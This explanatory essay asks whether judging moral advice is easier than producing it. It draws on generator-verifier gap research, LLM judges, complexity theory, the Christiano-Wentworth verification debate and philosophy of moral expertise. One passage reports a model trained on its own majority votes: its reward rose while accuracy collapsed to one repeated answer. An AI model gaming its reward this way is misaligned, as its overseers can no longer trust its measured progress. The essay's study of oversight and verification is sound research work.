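# Whether judging moral answers is easier than producing them

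## What it means for judging to be easier than producing

Judging an answer and producing one are different abilities, and in many fields people are better at judging. Plenty of readers can tell a good novel from a bad one without being able to write a good one. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have had reason to ask whether a person or a language model that could not work out a good answer to a moral question can still recognise one.

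A generator is a person or system that produces an answer. A verifier, or judge, is a person or system that assesses a proposed answer. The same person can be both, such as someone who drafts a difficult letter and then rereads it before sending it.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how long it takes to solve a task with how long it takes to check the solution. Solving a sudoku is slow because the solver has to try many candidates against the constraints, while checking a finished grid is trivial. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum, since the obvious check is to add them again. Checking can also take longer than producing. Anyone can propose the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli" in a second, but finding out whether it is good for a general population would take years.

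Much of the difference comes from what checking an answer involves. The rules of sudoku provide a decisive check, a test that settles whether an answer is correct without relying on the kind of judgment in question. A person doesn't need to be good at sudoku to apply them. A long enough trial might provide a decisive check for the diet, but it would be very expensive.

People can also make checking easier by preparing for it. Wei gives the example of a competition maths problem, where anyone holding the answer key can mark a proposed answer at once. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that somebody has to write the key. Writing it is production from scratch, and any mistake in it will later count as correct. Wei's first condition for an easily verified task is that "everyone agrees what good solutions are". Some moral questions meet this condition, but hard cases cannot, because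 they are defined as the ones on which informed, careful people still disagree after hearing each other's reasons.

### The gap as a number

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the idea that verifying is easier than producing. Let f be a generator, and let u(x, y) be the score, or utility, of answer y to question x. In arithmetic, the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. J(f) is the average score of f's answers.

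The verifier g has no access to u. It has only its own estimate, û_g(x, y), which might be a mark from 1 to 10. A rule w converts these marks into weights, and the simplest rule keeps every answer above some threshold and discards the others. Write f[w(û_g)] for the generator's answers after this reweighting. The generator–verifier gap is then

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

It is how much better the answers are, on average, when a verifier selects among them than when they are used without selection. The verifier may be the generator itself or a separate judge.

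Under this definition, even a mediocre judge can produce a positive gap as long as its marks tend to be higher for better answers, because the gap does not compare the verifier's accuracy at judging with anyone's accuracy at answering. The gap also depends on whose answers the verifier is sorting. Song and colleagues point out that a generator that is already right 99% of the time leaves at most one percentage point to gain, and that its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. They therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement.

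More important for ethics, the definition presupposes u. The verifier's score û_g determines which answers are kept, but both averages use the true score u. Without u, an observer couldn't tell whether the selection had helped. In mathematics, the answer key supplies u. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for short fiction, which has no answer key, using scores from a stronger model, GPT-5.2. A model used this way is called an LLM judge, and it often works from a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria. Such a measurement shows that selection improves the stories as scored by GPT-5.2, so it is less informative to a reader who distrusts those scores. Whether ethics has anything that could stand in for u is disputed.

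Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and gives two independent answers to a question with a single right answer. Both are right in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6), exactly one is right in 48% (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and neither is right in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). A verifier then keeps one of the two answers. Its choice matters only when exactly one is right, and in those cases it picks the right answer with probability q. The share of right answers after selection is therefore 0.36 + 0.48q.

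| Chance q of picking the right answer from a mixed pair | Right answers after selection | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 55% | about −5 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 72% | +12 |
| 1 | 84% | +24 |

A verifier that chooses between two answers at random gives the same accuracy as having no verifier. One that picks the wrong answer slightly more often than the right one lowers accuracy. Even a perfect verifier reaches only 84%, because both answers are wrong in the remaining pairs.

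Motwani and colleagues derive the general form of this calculation. For two answers to the same question, the gap is the average of

(difference in quality) × (q − ½),

where q is the chance that the judge prefers the better answer of that pair. In the example the difference is 1 in 48% of pairs and 0 in the others, which gives 0.48(q − ½). So there are two ways to have no gap. The generator's answers may all be equally good, which leaves nothing to select, or the judge may be unable to tell them apart.

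The formula also weights each choice by how much the two answers differ. Suppose a judge chooses correctly in three pairs whose answers differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and wrongly in a fourth pair whose answers differ by 0.8. The judge is right three times out of four, but the gap is negative, at about −0.06. This matters for advice, because a judge might be good at recognizing tactful phrasing but occasionally prefer a disastrous recommendation.

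(A warning about vocabulary. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses nearly the same term for how far a verifier falls short of perfect selection. In the table that shortfall is 24 points at q = 0.5 and zero at q = 1, so a large gap in that sense is bad news.)

### What there is to judge in a moral answer

A moral answer contains a verdict and the reasoning behind it, whereas a finished sudoku is only a grid. Suppose a woman asks whether to keep telling her father, who has dementia, that his oldest friend has died. He has asked after the friend every day this week, he forgets the news by evening, and he grieves again each time he hears it. An adviser replies that she should stop telling him, because the truth hurts him each time and he cannot remember it. The verdict is the conclusion that she should stop. The moral reasoning is the considerations the adviser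 cites and the weight given to each. People can share a verdict while disagreeing about the reasoning. "Judging" this reply could mean at least four things.

Judging could mean accepting or rejecting the verdict alone. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), which studies factual questions, separates two errors: rejecting a correct answer and accepting an incorrect one. It also corrects for the score a verifier could get by approving everything. If nine in ten answers are correct, approving them all gives 90% accuracy, so only accuracy above 90% counts as skill. The same correction should apply to anyone who simply agrees with advice that is mostly sensible.

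Judging could also mean choosing between two replies. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is less demanding than accepting or rejecting a single answer. A perfect accept-or-reject judge can always choose between options by testing each one, but a perfect chooser cannot necessarily accept or reject, because the choosing task guarantees that one option is right. Choosing can even succeed for irrelevant reasons. A small model trained on the answer options alone, without the questions, picked the right one of two in 83% of items on a test of truthfulness. The better of two replies about the father may still be bad advice. Screening, which rejects defective answers, is therefore different from ranking, which orders the answers that survive.

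Judging the reasoning is another task, because someone can give a sound verdict for bad reasons. The adviser might have reached the same conclusion because repeating the news is tiresome for the family.

The last task is finding a flaw, such as that the reply ignores what happens if a neighbour mentions the funeral. One serious flaw is enough to reject an answer, but failing to find any is only weak evidence that the answer is good. This kind of judging also requires production, because the critic has to think of the objection. Seeing the force of an objection that someone else has raised is a different task, and probably an easier one. The same distinction applies to experiments on people. In a production task, participants state moral reasons in their own words, while in a recognition task they rate or rank reasons that the experimenter supplies.

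"Producing" also covers tasks of different difficulty. Chandak and colleagues compare answering a question to throwing a dart: a bigger board is easier to hit, but saying exactly where its edge runs can be hard. When many answers are right, producing one gets easier, but judging a borderline case may not. There are many decent things to say to a grieving friend, and most people can think of one, but it is harder to judge whether a particular comforting half-truth goes too far. If the task is to find the best thing to say, fewer answers are right, and producing one may become harder than judging one.

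### Less effort or fewer mistakes

"Easier" can mean requiring less effort or being more reliable, and the sudoku example combines the two. Wei measures effort in time, while *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counts the tool calls that a model makes when it searches for an answer and when it verifies one. For reliability, *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built on difficult mathematics, compares the share of solution steps that a model gets right with the share of those steps that it judges correctly.

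Judging an answer can take less work than producing it without being more reliable. Someone can spend ten minutes reading an answer that took a week of careful thought, and their verdict may still be no better than chance. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) therefore requires separately that a verifier be sound, so that what it accepts tracks the truth, and that it take little effort to run. Checking a sudoku grid takes little work, but Song and colleagues found that only the largest language models they tested improved their answers much by checking them. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), a verifier's reliability also varies with the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the generator.

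Judging moral advice clearly takes less effort than producing it. People form a view of a piece of advice in seconds, and a language model can score it almost as fast. The open question is whether judging is also more reliable, which is what the generator–verifier gap measures.

Whether judging is easier than producing matters to anyone who takes advice. A person with a hard decision may ask a friend, a priest and a chatbot, get three different replies, and have to choose one. If judging is easier, asking around is worthwhile even for someone who had no idea what to do. Otherwise, their choice of adviser will be only about as good as the moral thinking that left them needing advice. Philosophers call a version of this the credentials problem, the difficulty of recognizing moral expertise in others when you lack it yourself.

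Whether judging is easier than producing matters for language models because developers train them on judgments of their answers, some made by people and some by other models. Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that 56.4% of language-model use is open-ended, a category that includes advice and has no answer key to train against. They also show, for an idealised version of the training procedure, that a small training step changes the average quality of a model's answers in proportion to the gap, so a judge with a negative gap would make the model worse.

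A judge can also be useful at first and fail later. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model on maths problems whenever its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. Early on, this worked about as well as training with the correct answers. With longer training on some of the problem sets, the reward rose sharply while accuracy collapsed, and the model ended up giving nearly the same final answer to every problem. Held-out problems with known answers revealed the failure, but it is less clear what would reveal it in a model that gives moral advice.

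There are three views on whether judging moral answers is easier than producing them. The first is that judging is easier, because people and models can often recognise a good moral answer that they could not have produced. The second is that judging is just as hard, because telling a good moral answer from a bad one takes the same understanding as producing a good one. The third is that judging is easier only when there is a decisive way to check the answer.

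## The case that judging is easier

People who hold that judging is easier give three main reasons. A judge doesn't have to search for an answer, as the person producing it does. Other people can help the judge by pointing out flaws in the answer. And in ethics, someone judging another person's case usually has less at stake than the person who has to act.

### Searching and checking

A person producing an answer has to find it among all the answers they might give, whereas a judge starts with an answer. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives an example from cryptography. Recovering two 1000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second because the checker only has to multiply them.

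Computer scientists study this difference using two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check within a limit of the same kind. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem. Nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P, but most computer scientists believe that some are not (P ≠ NP). If they are right, some problems have solutions that are always quick to check but not always quick to find.

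One problem in NP is to decide whether a map of towns and roads allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once, called a Hamiltonian cycle. Someone can check a proposed trip through 20 towns by confirming that each town appears once and that the 20 roads exist. Finding such a trip is harder, because there are about 60 million billion orders in which to visit the towns. Some algorithms avoid trying them all, but no known algorithm keeps the number of steps within a fixed power of the number of towns.

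Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, used this problem to test whether a language model could learn to judge without learning to produce. They trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on 1,000 examples, each containing a map of ten towns, a genuine round trip, and an ordering of the towns that did not form one. On 200 new examples, the model scored the genuine trip higher 99.3% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. They then had the same model write one trip for each map. None was correct, even for the maps it had trained on.

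The way the model scored answers explains how this is possible. Its score for answer y to question x was

β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π_ref is the probability that the model gave the answer before training, π is the probability afterwards, and β is a positive constant. So the score depends on how much more probable an answer has become, and not on how probable it is. Suppose training raises the probability of each correct trip from one in a billion to one in ten million, while no wrong answer becomes more probable. The model then scores every correct trip above every wrong one, but it will still almost never write a correct trip. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Such a model can score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ even if its chance of producing a right answer has grown by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β).

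The experiment shows that a model can judge some kinds of answer without being able to produce them. But the test of judging was fairly easy. The model only had to choose between two trips, and a random ordering of the towns would use about six roads that don't exist, so a judge could often spot a wrong answer without checking it fully. The model also had only one attempt at producing a trip for each map, so its success rate was very low but may not have been zero. It also learned from 1,000 correctly labelled pairs. A short program can label round trips, but in ethics somebody would have to decide which answer was right.

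In ethics, the search is for options and reasons. The woman whose father keeps asking after his dead friend may think she can only tell him again or lie. A nurse suggests asking him what he and his friend used to do together. The woman might have taken months to think of this, but she can see at once that it spares him the news without a lie. This fits the search argument well, although P and NP support it only by analogy. They concern the number of steps needed to solve precisely defined problems, and nobody has a precise definition of a good reply to the father. The argument also assumes that finding the answer is the hard part. If she already knows all the options and can't decide between them, hearing one of them suggested helps her very little.

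### Confirming a flaw that someone else has found

A judge may have to search too, because a flaw in an answer can be as hard to find as the answer itself. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method fails. After that, anyone who worked through Heawood's map could confirm the flaw.

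The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar argument about computer code in the comments on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by fellow researcher John Wentworth. Christiano agrees that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, since a reviewer has to check everywhere an attacker could have hidden one. But when someone correctly points to a hole in a particular place, it is usually easy to confirm. So a person who could not have found the hole can still judge the program, with help from people or AI systems that look for holes.

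Like a Hamiltonian cycle, a flaw is hard to find and easy to confirm, but there may be no short proof that no flaws exist. Another commenter on Wentworth's post raises this objection to Christiano. If programmers fix every problem an AI system reports, they still have no reason to trust the code when the reports stop, unless they trust the system to have found everything. Two problems can also be easy to fix separately but hard to fix together.

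Moral advice often works by pointing out a flaw. Suppose a man is deciding whether his mother, who has started having falls, should move in with his family. He has asked his mother, his wife and his brother, and they all think she should. His wife will be with her in the mornings before going to work, and a paid carer will come from lunch until three. A colleague asks who will be in the house between half past three and six. It will be his fourteen-year-old daughter, whom nobody has asked.

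| Step | After the colleague's question |
|---|---|
| Suspecting that the agreed plan leaves someone out | The man is spared this |
| Going through a weekday hour by hour until the gap appears | The man is spared this |
| Confirming that his daughter would be alone with her grandmother | The man does this in seconds, because he knows when everyone gets home |
| Deciding whether this is unfair to her | The man still has to do this, but he now knows what to think about |
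| Weighing it against his mother's safety | The man still has to do this, and it is no easier than before |

Four adults failed at the first two steps. Each of them knew when school finished, so they had all the information they needed, but they never put it together. This is the strongest kind of example for the view that judging is easier, because the man immediately recognises an objection he had missed for weeks.

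But the colleague's question does not settle what he should do. If the family can afford a carer until six, the objection leads to a better plan. Otherwise, he has to choose between burdening his daughter and leaving his mother in a flat where she keeps falling.

### Judging someone else's case

The man also had a reason not to notice the gap. Leaving the afternoons to his daughter saved him from paying for a carer, and people can overlook those who lose from a plan that suits them. The colleague had nothing to gain either way. Legal systems guard against this danger by barring judges from cases in which they have an interest. On this view, someone may judge other people's dilemmas well even if they handle their own badly, because self-interest distorts their own answers more than their assessment of other people's.

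People can also respond to a reason that they can't put into words. Suppose a man is dissatisfied with his sister's apology and doesn't know why. A friend remarks that she said she was sorry he was upset, but never said she was sorry for what she did. He sees immediately that this is what had been bothering him. He could not have written that explanation, but he could tell that it was right when he heard it. (Psychologists have compared the two abilities directly, by giving people both recognition tasks and production tasks.)

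The point about self-interest supports this view less than it seems to, because it mostly compares people in different positions, not judging with producing. If the colleague has nothing to gain from the arrangement, he should be better at producing advice as well as judging it. The person who receives the advice usually does have a stake. The man would have to pay for the extra hours of care, and he could easily persuade himself that his daughter won't mind. So the argument supports asking outsiders to judge moral advice, such as people who rate a chatbot's replies to strangers, much more than it supports trusting someone to choose among pieces of advice about their own life.

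The apology example is harder to assess. The man's sense of recognition is some evidence that the friend is right, but another equally neat explanation might have felt just as right to him.

### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth thinks the intuition that judging is easier comes from a biased selection of problems. People who have studied P and NP are used to thinking about problems in NP, and a problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check. He argues that they are entitled to conclude only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

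His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop rather than run forever. Producing one is easy, since a program that prints one word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly judge, for every program, whether it halts.

Christiano replied that most people's intuition comes from everyday experience, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He also thinks the halting example only shows that borderline cases are hard to judge. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments and a stricter definition of "tall". But a customer who receives that pile can ask for a taller one, and someone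 who receives a baffling program can send it back.

Wentworth answered that everyday experience is selected too. People mostly delegate the tasks whose results they can check, so those are the tasks that come to mind. One of Wei's examples, a website like Instagram, shows how this can happen. Such a site takes a team of engineers many years to write, but checking that it works properly is quick. Wentworth holds, however, that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure, and a user who is happy with how a site works will rarely try to find out whether it is secure. He adds that reviewing papers only seems easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. He suggests that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence.

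Christiano replied that if including an error carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. This seems right, because a comparison between judging and producing has to use the same standard for both, and in Wentworth's example only the judge must be perfect.

A related objection is that a producer can stick to what they understand, while a judge has to assess whatever they are given. A programmer who needs a program that halts will write one that obviously does. Someone checking another person's program may face unfamiliar methods, or code designed to look harmless. Rejecting confusing code doesn't protect the checker from code that only seems clear.

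Christiano accepts that such tricks exist, but expects that someone could point them out and that the judge would then see the problem. He had looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone had explained them. Wentworth was not persuaded. If some flaws are hard to recognise even after an explanation, people would mostly fail to notice them, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. He also pointed to juries, whose unreliability suggests to him that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has exposed a real problem in the other's argument. (Another commenter noted that juries might be unreliable for different reasons, such as courts explaining the legal criteria badly.)

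Christiano suggested that researchers could test the disagreement by looking for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise. They could do this in fields where independent evidence eventually shows who was right. For example, someone who argues that a piece of software is insecure can prove it by breaking in, even if a reviewer can't follow the argument. Christiano then left the discussion, and neither man had changed his mind.

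### Which parts carry over to ethics

Christiano's point about standards applies to ethics without much change. A reviewer who catches half of the errors is useful, and so is a friend who catches half of the bad advice someone receives, as long as the advice the friend misses isn't the most harmful.

His argument about flaws applies to some moral flaws and not others. The man with the ageing mother could confirm the colleague's objection because it rested on a fact about his daughter's afternoons. Suppose the colleague had said instead that he was giving too much weight to his mother's wish to stay out of a care home. He would understand the criticism immediately, but he couldn't confirm it by checking a fact. He would have to work out for himself how much the wish should count, which is the same work as producing an answer. So a helper can make it much easier to judge whether advice overlooks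 someone, gets a fact wrong or contradicts itself, but may help little in judging how it weighs one consideration against another. Wentworth's worry about selection also applies here, since the examples that make moral judging look easy, including the one about the daughter, tend to involve flaws that a fact can expose.

The proposal to settle disputes by demonstration works poorly for moral questions. Someone who claims that a program is insecure can prove it by breaking in, but there is no comparable way to prove that a promise should have counted for more. Even knowing the outcome may not settle the matter, since people who moved to another country years ago often still can't say whether it was the right decision.

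People can reject moral answers they don't understand, as they can with software, but doing so does more harm in ethics. While the man rejects one plan after another, his mother goes on living alone, so refusing an answer is also a choice that harms someone. A person who accepts only advice that already makes sense to them will also reject good advice that is unfamiliar, which may be the advice they most need.

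One commenter defends the link with P and NP by pointing out that a judge can always ignore the supporting argument and solve the problem again. Judging is then never harder than producing, at least for someone able to produce an answer. This argument works for a yes-or-no question with a definite answer. But in ethics, a judge who reaches a different conclusion from the adviser learns only that they disagree. Both answers may be acceptable, or the judge's may be wrong.

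Christiano extends his claim to philosophy. He thinks evaluating philosophy papers is meaningfully easier than writing them, especially if the papers have to include a convincing justification, though he acknowledges that the evidence is less objective there and that other people's intuitions differ. He is probably right about the papers, because writing a good one takes an original idea, and many readers can recognise an original idea that they would never have had. But philosophers regularly admire a paper and reject its conclusion, so recognising good work in ethics is not the same as recognising a correct verdict.

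## The case that judging is as hard as producing

A reader who admires a philosophy paper but rejects its conclusion is relying on their own view of the question. People who think judging moral answers is as hard as producing them hold that readers have nothing better to rely on, so anyone who lacks the understanding to give good moral advice can't recognise it either.

Plato's *Charmides* contains an early version of this argument. Critias defines wisdom as knowledge about knowledge, which lets the wise man tell what he and other people know and don't know. Socrates asks how such a man would distinguish a real doctor from a pretender. Talking about knowledge in general won't help, because a doctor understands health and disease. The wise man would have to judge whether the doctor's claims about health are true and whether his treatments are right, and he can't do that without knowing medicine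 himself. Socrates concludes that the wise man, like any other craftsman, will "only know his fellow in art or wisdom, and no one else".

Socrates is attacking Critias's definition here, not discussing moral advice. An obvious objection is that patients can see whether they get better. A man with an infected foot needs no medical knowledge to notice that the swelling has gone down. This check is far from perfect, since many patients recover whatever the doctor does, which helped bloodletting survive for centuries. But it gives people who know no medicine some evidence about whether a doctor is any good. Anyone who applies Plato's argument to ethics has to show that ethics offers no similar check.

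### The credentials problem

Most philosophers think that moral experts exist, according to *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The credentials problem is about finding one. The philosopher Michael Cholbi posed it in 2007, and Watson and Guidry-Grimes, in *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, describe how it arises in hospitals, where doctors and patients who are not moral experts have to decide whether an ethics consultant is doing a good job. The argument has four premises:

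1. A moral expert is someone who reliably gives correct moral advice and can justify it.
2. Experts don't need to find an expert, so the people looking for one are non-experts.
3. To use this definition as a test, a non-expert would have to tell whether the advice is correct and the justification adequate.
4. In complex cases, non-experts don't know enough to tell.

It follows that the definition gives non-experts no usable test, even if it is exactly right.

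Suppose a woman's half-brother needs a kidney. She is a match, but she hasn't spoken to him since he stole from their mother ten years ago. A retired judge tells her that she ought to donate, and her minister tells her that she is free to refuse. She could tell who is right only if she already knew the answer. The minister points to the theft, and the judge points to the years of dialysis her half-brother will otherwise face, but she had already thought of both. She wanted to know whether the theft weakens his claim on her, and she still has only their word for that.

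She could also look at how they live. Some philosophers add that moral experts must be motivated by their own advice, and this at least seems observable. If the judge once gave a kidney to a stranger, she knows that he means what he says. But people can live faithfully by mistaken principles. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, made this point about the utilitarian Peter Singer when Pierson and Gibert interviewed her for *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. Even if Singer followed his principles meticulously, she said, people might still wonder whether they were true. Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory, so the woman would also have to know which theory that is.

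The fourth premise is the weak one. It is plausible in the kidney case, because the woman already understands every consideration and is stuck on how to weigh them. It is less plausible in the case of the daughter whose father kept asking after his dead friend. She couldn't think of what to say, but she saw at once that the nurse's suggestion was good. Anyone who assumes that non-experts never know enough to judge an answer is also assuming that judging one takes the same knowledge as producing one, which is the point in dispute.

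Non-experts can also test an adviser on easy questions. If the minister thought it fine to promise the kidney and back out on the morning of the operation, the woman would stop listening to him. This test screens out bad advisers but is not much use for ranking the rest, because nearly every adviser she might consider would pass.

### Judging the adviser instead of the advice

People who can't assess an answer often assess the person who gave it. They ask whether the person has been right before, whether other experts agree, what qualifications the person has, and how well the person defends their views in an argument. These signs work reasonably well in the sciences, but sceptics about identifying moral experts think all four fail in ethics.

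A track record is a list of earlier answers that turned out to be right, so the woman would have to know which of the judge's earlier answers were right. If those were hard cases too, she has the same problem several times over. Agreement among experts would impress her if she had reason to think the experts reliable, but that is what she is trying to find out. (On many of the questions people most want settled, moral philosophers disagree anyway.)

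Qualifications show that someone has studied ethics, but they don't guarantee that the person's moral judgments are correct. Singer's criteria for moral expertise are sound reasoning, some understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the main theories, relevant factual information and time to think. McGrath replied to Pierson and Gibert that undergraduates who had paid attention in an introductory course would meet these criteria. Philosophy professors fully meet them and still contradict one another, so some professors must be wrong.

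The woman can learn a little more from how her advisers argue, since she can notice when one contradicts himself or gets a fact about transplants wrong. But both may be consistent and well informed. She may then side with the better speaker, which would favor the retired judge, who has had a lot of practice.

Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, proposes a way to judge who is morally reliable without checking anyone's verdicts. People facing an important moral decision often put it off while they gather information, look for their own biases and talk to others, because they expect this to improve their judgment. Moral philosophers spend much longer on the same activities, with more training and better-informed critics. Lohmar argues that anyone who trusts their own later judgment over their first reaction should therefore also think moral philosophers more reliable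 than the average person.

This is a good reason to prefer a careful adviser to a hasty one. The argument works only if reflection corrects people's biases more than it entrenches them, which Lohmar thinks is likely because philosophers criticize one another so much. But the comparison is with the average person, so the signs of expertise don't help the woman choose between the judge and the minister if both have thought about the question for years.

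### Calibrating moral judgment

McGrath thinks the underlying difficulty is that people have no independent way to calibrate moral judgment. If a weather app predicts rain in the next half hour, its user can go outside and see. A customer who knows nothing about making shoes can tell which cobbler's shoes are comfortable and durable. But when Singer and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, give different answers to a moral question, people have to use their own moral judgment to decide who is right.

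Pierson and Gibert raised a further worry with her: people with unreliable moral judgment will choose advisers who agree with them, so their advisers will be unreliable too. Someone with a terrible sense of direction doesn't have this problem, because they can still find out who has a good one.

This is partly right, and some arithmetic shows which part. Imagine a series of yes-or-no moral questions that have right answers, and a judge who gets 70% of them right. The judge agrees with an adviser when both are right or both are wrong. If the adviser is right with probability a, and the two make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

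0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a.

The result rises with a, so the judge agrees more often with better advisers, including advisers better than the judge.

| Adviser | How often the adviser is right | How often the judge agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Good, with independent mistakes | 90% | 66% |
| Poor, with independent mistakes | 60% | 54% |
| Makes exactly the judge's mistakes | 70% | 100% |

So a fallible judge can in principle find someone more reliable than they are. But the judge would have to ask each adviser well over a hundred questions to distinguish 66% agreement from 54% with reasonable confidence, and few people get that much moral advice in a lifetime. More worryingly, the last row shows that an adviser with the judge's own blind spots appears perfect.

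McGrath accepts that ethics differs from other fields only in degree. She suggests that if one person has often disagreed with another, and has usually come to agree after reflection or experience, the first has some reason to trust the second about their current disagreements. Suppose the woman's aunt once told her that she owed her teenage son an apology for reading his messages. The woman thought this was absurd, but a year later she agreed. If this has happened many times, she has a reason to ask her aunt about the kidney. That reason is weaker if her aunt wore her down than if something else changed her mind, such as finding that a colleague had been reading her own messages.

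Andow (2015) argues in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable* that philosophers get enough feedback on the quality of their intuitions. But if that feedback comes mostly from other philosophers, it is only as good as those philosophers' judgment.

### Using people's lives as a check

Other defenders of moral expertise think laypeople do have an independent way to check moral advice, which is to see what happens to those who take it. Suppose a shopkeeper makes every decision for his grown son, who works for him, and they quarrel constantly. A neighbour advises the shopkeeper to hand over the accounts to his son and stop overruling him. A year later they have stopped quarrelling, and the son no longer talks about leaving. Nothing else important has changed in their lives.

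An onlooker who knows the family, and has ordinary beliefs about what makes people resentful or content, can infer that the neighbour's advice was right. One success might be luck, but if most people who take her advice find that their lives improve in similar ways, the best explanation may be that she knows something about how people ought to treat one another. The onlooker can then trust her about other matters, even without having been able to come up with the advice.

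The onlooker has used some moral judgment in counting the peace in the shop as an improvement rather than a sign that the son has given up. They have also assumed that treating people rightly tends to make their lives go better. Defenders of the proposal admit this, but they think such judgments are too basic to replace the expert. This seems right in cases like the shopkeeper's, because many people can see that a family is happier without knowing how to make it so.

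The check becomes much less useful when doing right harms the person who does it. Suppose the neighbour advises a bookkeeper to report her employer for cheating pensioners, and she loses her job and then her house. Her life has got worse, but the advice may have been correct. An onlooker could count the pensioners' lives as well as hers, but would then have to decide how much a person should sacrifice for strangers, which is not an elementary question. The onlooker may also miss a wrong because the person wronged keeps quiet. If the shopkeeper made peace with his son by giving the dull work to a daughter who never complains, the onlooker may notice only that father and son now get along.

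Some questions would remain open even if the onlooker could see everything. If the woman donates her kidney, her half-brother recovers and she is glad, this shows that donating did some good, but not that she was obliged to do it. Plato has Socrates draw a similar distinction near the end of the dialogue. Medicine can give health and a pilot can save lives, but knowing whether such things are of real benefit takes knowledge of good and evil. Judging whether the woman was obliged to donate takes a great deal of that knowledge, while recognising that a family is happier takes only a little.

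The proposal also requires someone who can follow many advisees for a long time, which is easiest in a close-knit community. Someone comparing two replies to a stranger's dilemma usually doesn't learn what the stranger did.

### Ethics consultants in hospitals

Hospital ethics consultants give moral advice professionally, and their colleagues see a lot of it. Watson and Guidry-Grimes, who work in a hospital ethics department, think these consultants can be moral experts, meaning people competent to help others make better moral decisions. They point out that medicine has a credentials problem too. They write that nobody thinks scores on the American medical licensing exams correlate strongly with being a good doctor, and that track records are hard to find even in internal medicine. If the credentials problem were enough to rule out moral expertise, it would also rule out medical expertise.

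They also report that four colleagues with different approaches to ethics agree, in the vast majority of consultations, on what matters and what to recommend. One is a Kantian, one thinks moral judgment is a matter of particular cases rather than principles, one is a pragmatist, and one won't commit to any approach. This is some evidence against Cholbi, since the four can hardly all have the correct theory.

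Their agreement rests on principles the field already accepts. For example, a patient who is capable of deciding may refuse treatment, and a relative deciding for an unconscious patient should choose what the patient would want. A doctor or nurse who knows these principles can notice when a consultant ignores them. So hospitals can judge whether a consultant applies the accepted principles competently, and most consultations may need no more than that. But agreement within one department is weak evidence about cases where people dispute the principles themselves.

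Watson and Guidry-Grimes acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether an ethics consultant's advice was good. A surgeon usually knows when an operation has gone wrong, but an ethics consultant works in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a "wicked" learning environment, where feedback is missing or distorted. Some hospitals measure how long patients stay after a consultation, but a shorter stay may not be what the patient needed. Praise from the staff who asked for the consultation may show only that the consultant told them what they hoped to hear. Watson and Guidry-Grimes conclude that moral expertise in hospitals is plausible, but that whether any particular consultant has it is an open question.

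### Considerations that the judge doesn't think of

An answer can be bad because of what it leaves out. Even a judge who ignores the adviser and looks only at the answer then has to think of the missing consideration without help from the answer.

Suppose a woman wants to publish a memoir that describes her brother's addiction. An adviser tells her to go ahead because the book is truthful, it may help other families, and her brother has read the chapter and agreed to it. All of this is true, but her brother is living in her spare room and has nowhere else to go, so he may not have felt able to say no. She knows where he lives, but unless she connects that with his consent, the advice will seem complete to her.

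Lohmar notes that people who have thought hard about a moral question often find that their first reaction missed an important consideration. He also thinks that someone reflecting alone takes longer and longer to find each new consideration. A judge who spends ten minutes on an answer is therefore likely to miss the same considerations as its author.

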